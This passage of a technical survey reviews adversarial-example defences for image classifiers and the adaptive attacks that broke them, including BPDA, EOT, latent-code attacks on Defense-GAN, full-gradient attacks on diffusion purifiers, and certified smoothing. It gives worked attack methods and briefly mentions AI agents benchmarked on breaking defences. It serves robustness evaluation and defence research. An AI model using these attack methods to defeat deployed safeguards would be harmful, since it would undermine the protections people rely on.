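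Small changes to a gradient compound over a long chain of steps. After 1,000 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 1% at each step has about 0.004% of its original size, while one that grows by 1% at each step is about 21,000 times its original size.

Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine conference defences and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially.

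### The warning signs

The same paper lists five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, which suggests that the longer attack is getting stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change does not succeed on every image.
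- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case. Defense-GAN's published results show at least two of them.

The clearest is the gap between the black-box and white-box results, noted earlier for one classifier. The table shows that the black-box attacker did better by 5 to 7 points for all four classifiers and both substitutes. Following the signs of the white-box gradients was probably little better than adding random noise, but the substitute's gradients pointed towards real weaknesses of an undefended classifier.

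The C&W attack, which had no limit on the size of the change, also failed on most images. An attacker with no limit can turn a 3 into an ordinary 8, which the generator will reproduce and the classifier will label as an 8. Such an attack should therefore succeed nearly every time, yet the defended system was wrong on at most 8.4% of MNIST digits. Athalye and colleagues put the highest error rate across all the models in the Defense-GAN paper at 30%, and concluded that unrolling the search had broken the gradients. The attack also ran for only 100 steps, while they ran their own attacks for between 100 and 10,000, as many as each needed to converge.

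The results also hint at the one-step sign, because one step of FGSM did slightly more damage than the many-step C&W attack on classifiers A and D. But the differences are only 0.1 and 0.3 points, and the two attacks limit the change to the input in different ways.

### BPDA: a stand-in for the missing gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with a step that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the whole defence normally to see what it does to the image, but uses a simpler function in place of the awkward step when computing the gradient. A cleaner $g$ should leave an image almost unchanged, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input. The gradient then becomes

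$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes how the classifier's output would change if the cleaned image changed, and uses the result to alter the original pixels.

Suppose an image has one pixel, and the cleaner rounds it to the nearest tenth. The classifier computes the score $10u - 5.7$ from the rounded value $u$ and outputs "A" if the score is positive. The pixel starts at 0.62, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. After a tiny change, the pixel still rounds to 0.6, so the true gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. If the attacker treats the cleaner as the identity when computing the gradient, the gradient is 10, which means that making the pixel darker should lower the score. The table shows the attack in steps of 0.03.

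| Step | Pixel | After rounding | Score of the real system | Score if the attacker leaves out the rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

After three steps the rounded value drops to 0.5 and the answer changes to "B". The last column shows why the attacker should keep the real cleaner when running the system forwards. An attacker who ignored the rounding would stop after two steps, believing the attack had worked, while the real system still answered "A". Athalye and colleagues found that an attack that replaced the cleaner in both directions was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

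Each BPDA step is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. The stand-in can also be more complex than the identity function. *Keep It Real*, which studies image compression as a form of purification, uses a U-Net as one of its stand-ins.

### EOT: averaging over the defence's random choices

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, handles randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ before classifying, the attacker aims at the average result and estimates its gradient from $n$ random draws:

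$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Suppose a defence chooses between two cleaners by coin toss. Brightening a certain pixel raises the loss the attacker wants to maximise at a rate of 3 with one cleaner, but lowers it at a rate of 1 with the other. An attacker who looks at a single toss will darken the pixel half the time. Averaged over both cleaners, brightening raises the loss at a rate of 1, so it is the better choice against a fresh toss. Attacking many copies of MagNet's autoencoder at once worked for the same reason.

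One of the conference defences resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random. Its inventors dismissed an attack that covered many of these choices at once as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce this to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the image fooled the system ten times out of ten. Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and averaging gradients over ten random draws at each step was enough to defeat it.

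Attacking some defences takes both BPDA and EOT. One group of image-cleaning defences at the conference included JPEG compression, a method that drops random pixels and fills them in again, and a method that rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs. The strongest had kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet in its original tests. The attack used BPDA against the compression and BPDA with EOT against the two random methods, and accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that the inventors had considered.

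### PixelDefend

PixelDefend, from Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, rests on the same idea as Defense-GAN but uses a different generative model. A PixelCNN reads an image row by row and predicts the probability of each pixel's value from the pixels before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The product of the pixels' predicted probabilities measures how typical the whole image is of the training data. PixelDefend tries to find the most probable image near the input. It goes through the pixels in order and gives each the most probable value within 16 of its original value on the 0–255 scale. Each choice affects later predictions, so cleaning one small CIFAR-10 photograph takes more than a thousand steps in sequence.

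With an ordinary ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% on clean images. At an L∞ budget of 8 it was 78% under the C&W attack and 46% under the strongest attack tried. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the cleaner and classifier together, and gave three reasons for thinking that such attacks would rarely work:

- They unrolled the cleaning process and ran a many-step attack through it. The gradients vanished, and the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals. Making 100 of them took about ten hours.
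- Gradient methods had done badly at finding more probable images, so they expected an attacker to have trouble with the same function.
- They had trained the generative model and the classifier separately, so a change that makes an image more probable should seldom also make the classifier wrong.

Later work undermined all three defences. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which does not need the gradient of the cleaning process, to reduce accuracy to 9% at the same perturbation budget, on a classifier with 95% accuracy on clean images. The gradient-free attack by Uesato and colleagues had reduced it to about 10%. The similar results from two quite different methods suggest that the errors were there all along. Both groups used slightly different versions of the generative model, so the exact figures might change with the original one.

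Uesato and colleagues also described the probabilities with smooth curves instead of 256 separate values, which let gradient methods raise an image's probability after all.

To test the third reason, Uesato and colleagues attacked a detector proposed by Song and colleagues, which used the PixelCNN to flag improbable images as attacks. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught 99.7% of PGD examples made by an attacker unaware of it. Uesato and colleagues then added the image's improbability to the attack's loss, so that the attack searched for images that were both misclassified and probable. The detector caught none of these, and the PixelCNN assigned them higher probabilities than the clean images they came from.

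Athalye and colleagues also found that PixelDefend added no robustness to a classifier that already had PGD-based adversarial training. Song and colleagues had reported about 70% accuracy at a budget of 8 when they combined PixelDefend with the weaker FGSM-based training.

The ten hours of computing are weak evidence that the defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that if two defences are equally easy to fool, but attacking one takes one second and attacking the other takes ten, the slower one is not more robust. The same argument applies to the claim that unrolling Defense-GAN's search takes too much computation.

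### Defense-GAN under BPDA

Defense-GAN held up better. Athalye and colleagues ran the same BPDA attack against its generator search instead of PixelDefend's cleaner, and MNIST accuracy fell to 55%. They report the attack's success rate as 45% in the main text, which matches the 55% accuracy, but as 50% in an appendix.

As in the perfect-projector experiment, errors in the real search made the defence harder to attack. The search returns a slightly different image from the one the attacker aimed for, so an adversarial example that only just succeeds may end up on the correct side of the classifier's decision boundary.

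BPDA's stand-in for the purifier, the identity function, probably also fits Defense-GAN less well than PixelDefend. It assumes that a change to the input reaches the classifier intact. PixelDefend can alter each pixel by at most 16 intensity levels, so its output stays close to its input. Defense-GAN's generator cannot reproduce most changes to individual pixels, so many of BPDA's changes would disappear before classification.

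The 55% was Defense-GAN's accuracy against one attack. A single successful attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists. In a 2018 talk, Carlini called completely defeating Defense-GAN an open challenge.

### Searching the latent codes

Jalal and colleagues met the challenge by combining the search over generated images with EOT. They looked for a generated image close to the original digit that would still fool the classifier after Defense-GAN's search had altered it a little. Random noise stood in for that alteration:

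$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\max_{i \neq y} Z(u)_i - Z(u)_y\Big], \qquad u = G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}, \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

Here $\tau$ is a list of random numbers, scaled so that the noise has length $\sigma$. The quantity in square brackets is positive when the classifier prefers a wrong label. The attack works as follows:

1. It finds the latent code whose image is closest to the original digit.
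2. It adds 100 different noise patterns to that image and computes the average loss.
3. It moves the code in the direction that raises this average, with a penalty for going over the budget.
4. It repeats these steps, runs the whole process several times, and keeps the best result.
5. The attacker submits the finished image, without noise, to the real Defense-GAN.

As in the perfect-projector experiment, the attack does not need to pass gradients through Defense-GAN's own search. It averages over noise, which favours images that stay misclassified after a small shift, so the imperfect projection no longer protects the classifier.

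Jalal and colleagues tested two versions of the defence, because Athalye and colleagues had used a much longer search than the original paper.

| Version of Defense-GAN | Search steps | Restarts | Noise length σ in the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Athalye and colleagues ran it | 20,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 3% |
| As in the original paper | 200 | 10 | 1 to 3.5, chosen for each image | 5% |

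The short search gives more varied reconstructions, so the attack had to allow for more noise, but this preserved only two more percentage points of accuracy. The 5% figure may slightly understate accuracy against a single attempt, because the attacker tried six noise lengths per image and the defence's answer can vary between runs.

### How large the changes were

The budget of 0.0051 looks tiny because it is divided by the number of pixels. For an MNIST image, the ordinary L2 distance is

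$$0.0051 \times 784 \approx 4.0$$

An attacker could reach this L2 distance by changing every pixel by about 0.14 on the 0–1 scale. The table lists it with the other L2 distances reported for MNIST.

| Change to an MNIST digit | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Average needed to fool the undefended classifier | 1.45 |
| Average needed against a perfect projector | 2.1 |
| Budgets in the other MNIST tests by Jalal and colleagues | 1.5 and 2.5 |
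| Limit in both attacks on the real Defense-GAN | 4.0 |
| Largest change that FGSM can make at an L∞ budget of 0.3 | 8.4 |

The attacks on the real Defense-GAN could therefore make changes nearly three times as large as the average needed without a defence. Jalal and colleagues describe 0.0051 as the average change in the earlier attack, but Athalye and colleagues report it as the maximum, so the limit was probably the same in both attacks.

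Defense-GAN may still withstand many changes of 1.5 or 2, and neither attack on the real system measured accuracy at those distances. However, an attacker may not need a distance of 4.0. The latent-code attack searches for the most damaging image within its limit rather than the smallest change that works, so many of its images might succeed with smaller changes.

Even with that concession, the original claim does not hold. Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracy of 95% or more under white-box FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.3, which allows an L2 change of up to 8.4. Accuracy of 3% to 5% at less than half that L2 distance shows that their attacks missed most of the errors. The comparison is not exact, because an L2 limit also lets an attacker change a few pixels by more than 0.3. A fair estimate of what Defense-GAN adds would require running the same attack at several distances on both Defense-GAN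 and an adversarially trained classifier.

### Adaptive tests after 2018

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of papers proposing defences that tested them against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences and lowered the accuracy of every one, in most cases to that of a baseline model.

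Tramèr and colleagues needed no new attack techniques. Many authors had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacks that are as simple as possible and target the whole defence, especially any preprocessing of the input. They note that when a denoising step has no usable gradient, the identity function is often a good enough substitute. They also found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because training on a weak attack doesn't prepare a model for a strong one.

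By 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *AutoAdvExBench*. They turned breaking defences into a benchmark for AI agents. The best agent of early 2025 broke 21% of the real defences and 54% of simplified versions written for teaching. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break each new set of defences.

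The warning signs remain useful for judging newer cleaners. *Keep It Real* reports that one compression model did well against attacks that used its true gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under BPDA and black-box attacks. Other models, which rebuild more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. Attacks using true gradients were usually the strongest against these models, or close to it. But BPDA with a U-Net sometimes did better at a budget of 16, which suggests that some masking remained.

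*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* applies similar checks to purifiers for AI agents that read web pages. Running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack on the second had stopped too early. A separate check on ten pages raised the attack's budget to 128 on the 0–255 scale, enough to turn any page a uniform grey. The two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but an attack with that large a budget should leave few others, so it may have missed errors at smaller budgets too.

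## Diffusion purification and denoising with a robustness guarantee

Many newer purifiers use a diffusion model in place of the GAN. The best known is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported higher robust accuracy than adversarial training, but later tests with better attacks cut the main figure by more than a third. A related method classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote, which allows a proof of robustness within a small radius.

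### Adding noise, then removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images by predicting the Gaussian noise, of varying strength, that is added to clean images during training. It can then make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

DiffPure starts partway through this process:

1. It mixes the input $x'$ with Gaussian noise $n$, which has a standard deviation of 1 in each pixel value: $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,n$. Here $\alpha$ is the share of the image's variance that remains.
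2. It runs the diffusion model backwards from that noise level to zero. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. The unchanged classifier labels the result.

For CIFAR-10, DiffPure keeps about 90% of the variance, so $\alpha = 0.9$. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale becomes 0.063. Mixing in the noise shrinks a change of that size to $0.063 \times \sqrt{0.9} = 0.060$. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1} = 0.32$, about five times the largest change the attack can make to a pixel.

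The noise hides the attack's overall pattern much less well. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of 0.060 in each has a Euclidean length of 3.3 overall. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 along any one direction, including that of the attack. The attack is therefore about ten times as large as the noise along that direction, and the denoiser may still respond to it.

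Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. The proof doesn't establish how close they are at the noise level DiffPure uses.

### Erasing the attack without erasing the content

More noise hides more of the attack, but it also hides more of the picture. The denoiser then has to invent the missing content, and it may produce an image of another class. Nie and colleagues bound the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the clean original $x$:

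$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2 + C\sqrt{1/\alpha - 1} + \text{a term for the denoiser's own movement}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the number of pixel values and on how certain the bound should be. For CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.9$ and 95% certainty, the middle term is about 27, while the attack's length $\|\delta\|_2$ is at most 3.5. The bound is lowest when no noise is added, so it describes the loss of content but can't show that purification removes the attack.

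In their tests, robust accuracy first rose and then fell as the noise increased, while clean accuracy fell steadily. The best noise level was lower for L∞ and L2 attacks than for StAdv, which bends the image instead of changing pixel values independently. Defense-GAN's number of search steps was similarly difficult to choose. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that a defender who trains without adversarial examples has no proper way to validate such settings.

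### The original results

Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 images per dataset. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and averaged gradients over 20 random runs. The table compares DiffPure with the best networks of the same type in their comparison that were adversarially trained without extra data. L∞ budgets are on the 0–255 scale.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
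|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.0% | 78.6% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4 | ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% | 39.3% |

DiffPure's advantage was much larger against attacks that were not used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept 19.2% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 1, compared with 70.9% for DiffPure. Under StAdv, the network kept 4.8% and DiffPure kept 55.0%.

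One experiment compared DiffPure with a method similar to Defense-GAN on photographs of faces. The classifier had to decide whether a person wore glasses, and the attack used BPDA and EOT at an L∞ budget of 16. Accuracy under attack was 10.8% with a search of a GAN's latent codes, 75.0% with a GAN and an encoder, and 90.6% with DiffPure. This shows that the GAN search was a weak defence, but BPDA later turned out to be a poor test of diffusion models.

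### Better gradients

A direct attack on DiffPure has to send gradients back through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this storage with the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients. The defence and budget were the same, so the original attack had failed to find many adversarial examples because its gradients were poor.

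The choice of attack mattered too. AutoAttack, a standard test for adversarially trained networks, was much weaker here than PGD and left accuracy at 63.6% even with better gradients. BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend, left it at 81.5%. As with Defense-GAN, the identity function that BPDA substitutes for the purifier when computing gradients is probably a poor approximation, because the purifier redraws much of the image.

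The L2 result held up much better. Lee and Kim measured 79.5% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 78.6%. This budget is small. Changing every pixel value by 8 out of 255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74 on the 0–1 scale, more than three times the budget.

Two further attacks gave similar L∞ results. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss on the intermediate denoised images and computes gradients one segment at a time, reported 46.9% robust accuracy. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used full gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 random runs per step, and reported 45.8% with a larger classifier, for which the original claim was 71.3%.

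An attacker can now compute exact gradients without storing the whole calculation. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, use a technique called checkpointing:

1. Run the purifier forwards, saving each intermediate image and the random noise but not the network's internal calculations.
2. Go back to the last step and recompute it from the saved image and noise.
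3. Compute that step's gradient, discard the calculation and move to the step before it.

The memory for the network's calculations no longer grows with the number of steps, but the attack takes about twice as long. On 510 CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ budget of 8, the attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 42.8%. Du and colleagues also tested a purifier built on an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks and improves it over 1,500 small random steps. Its accuracy was 6.1%, compared with the 54.9% earlier researchers had measured with BPDA.

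Small programming errors can also make a purifier look robust. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found that rounding could make the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. A more serious error affected MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The original test omitted the gradient through that guidance and gave an accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10. With that gradient included, accuracy was 25.8% using a majority vote over 128 purifications.

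### Scoring a random defence

DiffPure may give different answers when run repeatedly on the same image, so its robust accuracy also depends on how the evaluator counts failures. Kassis and colleagues compared two rules on 256 CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 17.2% when a single wrong answer in ten purifications counted as a failure, and 39.5% when the majority answer decided.

The strict rule fits a system that lets an attacker resubmit an image until the defence fails. MagNet's random choice of autoencoder carries the same risk. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates this risk. A majority vote over several purifications greatly reduces the risk for images that the system usually labels correctly.

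A test can overstate an attack's success if the attack stops at the first wrong answer, because some of its successes will depend on lucky draws of the purifier's noise. Du and colleagues saved the images from DiffAttack and purified each one 50 times. Averaging the classifier's outputs gave 61.6% accuracy, compared with the 46.9% originally reported.

Purifying each image only once also gives unreliable results in small tests. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per image, but from 55% to 58% with 50.

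The table collects the measurements of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8.

| Test | Classifier | Gradients | Final answer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Adjoint | One purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | Surrogate | One purification | 46.8% |
| Li, Sun and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Full | As in their test | 45.8% |
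| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Full | Majority of 10 | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | Full | All 10 must be right | 17.2% |
| Du and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | Full | Average of 50 | 42.8% |

Excluding results under the strict rule, the later figures lie between 39% and 47%, even though the classifiers and test images differ. Unlike HGD, DiffPure therefore has some robustness to L∞ attacks, but much less than it appeared to have in its original test.

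Robust accuracy falls similarly on ImageNet. At an L∞ budget of 4, Du and colleagues measured 22% with a ResNet-50 and 34% with a WideResNet-50-2, using 100 images. Kassis and colleagues measured 29.7% with the WideResNet-50-2 and a majority vote over eight purifications.

Kassis and colleagues also built an attack without a norm budget. It spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits them with a measure of visual similarity. Even with majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These figures aren't directly comparable with L∞ results, but they weaken the claim that diffusion protects against attacks of any kind.

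They argue that the failures occur because the attack steers the denoiser itself towards harmful outputs. Their proof describes this as changing the denoiser's parameters, which is confusing because the parameters stay fixed. The denoiser is a neural network, and an attacker can choose an input on which it behaves badly.

### More noise in NADD

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure does and then pulls the image back towards the input. The pull is meant to preserve content that the heavy noise would otherwise erase. Each early denoising step moves the image partway towards a target $x' + u$, where $x'$ is the attacked input and $u$ is a random change whose length lies between two limits. The lower limit keeps the target from matching $x'$ exactly, and the upper limit keeps it close enough to preserve the class.

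The pull toward the input has to stop before the last denoising steps. When Nguyen and colleagues kept it on throughout, robust accuracy fell nearly to zero because the system reproduced the adversarial perturbation. Defense-GAN's search could also reproduce a perturbation by matching the input too closely.

On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8, NADD kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 59.5% under PGD with EOT. The PGD figure is the better guide to robustness because PGD was the stronger attack. It is well above DiffPure's, and NADD uses few enough steps to compute full gradients. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to their noise and correction steps to future work, so 59.5% may be too high.

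Their ImageNet result is less certain. They report 44.2% at an L∞ budget of 4 under AutoAttack, which they call a record, 2.1 points above Lee and Kim's own purifier. But *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) lists that purifier's 42.15% as measured under PGD with EOT. If so, they compared NADD under what may be an easier attack with an older defence under a harder one.

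NADD is much faster than earlier diffusion defences. It takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 GPU, while DiffPure takes about 4 seconds. Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs the diffusion process eight times, takes 47 seconds.

### Realistic compression

An image compression model can also act as a purifier, because it discards detail and then rebuilds the picture. *Keep It Real* tests whether realistic reconstructions are harder to attack. Its main example, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. At a high setting, the model generates plausible detail, such as leaf texture, to replace what compression removed.

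The table gives accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and white-box PGD at an L∞ budget of 4.

| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

Realism more than doubled accuracy under the longest attack. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gain, since the realistic version kept 31% of its clean accuracy and the other version kept 17%. Accuracy had nearly stopped falling by 400 steps, and it approached zero at larger budgets, as it should if the attack works properly. These results are better evidence that the defence is hard to attack than a high score against one short attack would be.

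The same results show how much a short attack can overstate robustness. *Keep It Real* compares CRDR's 35.9% after ten steps with published figures of 38.7% for DiffPure and 42.2% for Lee and Kim's purifier, and concludes that the three are similarly robust. With more steps, CRDR fell to 19%, while Du and colleagues used 50 steps to reduce DiffPure to 22% on a ResNet-50. CRDR and DiffPure may well be similarly robust, but at about half the level the original comparison suggests.

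Compression is much faster. CRDR processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds on an RTX 3090, while Lee and Kim's purifier took more than an hour. But CRDR reduced clean accuracy. A less realistic compression model that discarded less detail kept 79%, 17 points more than CRDR.

### A test on fake speech

Audio purification involves a similar trade-off, because cleaning a recording can remove the faint traces that reveal synthetic speech. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) therefore purify each recording lightly, measure how much the detector's score changes, and purify it strongly only if the change is large. MagNet's second detector also measured how much the classifier's output changed after reconstruction.

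Kayhan and Yan report that the system remains effective against an adaptive attack. They call their main tests white-box, but the attacker is given the speech detector's parameters and no knowledge of the purifier, so the tests are oblivious in the terms used here.

### Comparison with adversarial training

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack for its main tests. Its rules exclude defences with random steps or an optimisation loop, so most purifiers don't qualify. AutoAttack tends to be the stronger attack against adversarially trained networks, while PGD with EOT tends to be stronger against diffusion purifiers. A fair comparison outside the ranking should therefore use each defence's lowest accuracy over the attacks tried.

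Adversarial training performs best on this basis. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% on CIFAR-10, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) reported 57.7% on ImageNet. The table compares these results with the purifiers' results.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8 | ImageNet, L∞ 4 |
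|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, exact gradients | 42.8% | 22–34% |
| NADD | 59.5% | 44.2%, AutoAttack only |
| CRDR, high realism | Not tested | 19.2% |
| Adversarial training, 2020–2021, similar classifiers | 63.4% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial training, 2023–2024, larger networks | 74% | 57.7% |

The newest networks lead partly because they are larger than the classifiers in the purification tests. But even the older networks, with classifiers of the same type, did better than DiffPure and, on CIFAR-10, than NADD.

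Combining purification with adversarial training doesn't reliably help. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained network, but they tested it with the same adjoint gradients that had made DiffPure alone look more robust than it was. *Keep It Real* put CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench and found lower accuracy every time. Diffusion models can also help by generating extra images for adversarial training. Nie and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models were the best generators for that purpose.

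### Randomised smoothing

All these figures come from attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. Randomised smoothing can prove that no change within a stated L2 distance alters the classifier's prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method turns a base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the image. If $f$ chooses that class with probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, the smoothed answer can't change within an L2 radius of

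$$R = \sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. For $p = 0.9$ it is 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

The formula comes from the case of a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the original image must lie 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, or 0.64, from the boundary. If an attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary by 0.64, half the noisy copies fall on each side and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary lets the attacker tie the vote with a smaller change.

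The guarantee is only that the smoothed classifier's prediction will not change within the certified radius, so a clean image that it mislabels may keep the same wrong label throughout. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a certified radius at least as large as a stated value.

### Putting a denoiser in front

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images, so $p$ is low and the radius is small or zero. Training a classifier on noisy images helps, but the defender then has to replace the existing classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *Denoised Smoothing* by placing a denoiser $D$ in front of a pretrained classifier and smoothing the combination $f(D(x))$.

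The proof holds for any classifier, so the guarantee stands even if the denoiser has adversarial examples and the attacker knows all its parameters. A poor denoiser makes the certified radius smaller but does not invalidate it. In principle, a defender could smooth HGD or MagNet's autoencoder in the same way, though neither was trained to remove noise this strong.

Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to match the clean image and others to restore the classifier's prediction. The second approach resembles training with HGD's loss, but it uses random noise instead of adversarial examples.

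Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, with no new training. They removed the noise in one step, which makes it practical to process many copies. To choose the right noise level for the model, a defender can rewrite DiffPure's mixing formula as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\Big(x' + \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;n\Big)$$

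The part in brackets is the image with Gaussian noise added, as smoothing requires. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on the 0–1 scale has a standard deviation of 1 on the −1 to 1 scale, which gives $\alpha = 0.5$.

DiffPure's $\alpha = 0.9$ corresponds to a $\sigma$ of only about 0.17 on the 0–1 scale. If the classifier were right on 90% of noisy copies at that level, the certified radius would be 0.21. An L∞ attack of 8 can have an L2 length of 1.74, more than eight times that radius. This makes DiffPure's heavier losses against L∞ attacks less surprising, even though these attacks change each pixel only slightly.

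### Certified accuracy and its costs

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. In *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used the diffusion model itself to classify CIFAR-10 images and certified more than 80% accuracy at a radius of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5. The best adversarially trained network that Nguyen and colleagues list kept 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5, but this result is not certified.

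These guarantees are small in L∞ terms. An ImageNet photograph with 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing every value by $0.5/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale, uses up an L2 radius of 0.5. The usual L∞ budget is 4 steps. Covering an L∞ budget of 8 steps on CIFAR-10 would require an L2 radius of 1.74. More noise can raise the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

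This also takes a lot of computation, because the defender can only estimate $p$ from noisy copies and has to allow for sampling error. The table gives the largest radius that the defender can claim with 99.9% confidence when $\sigma = 0.5$ and every copy gets the same label.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
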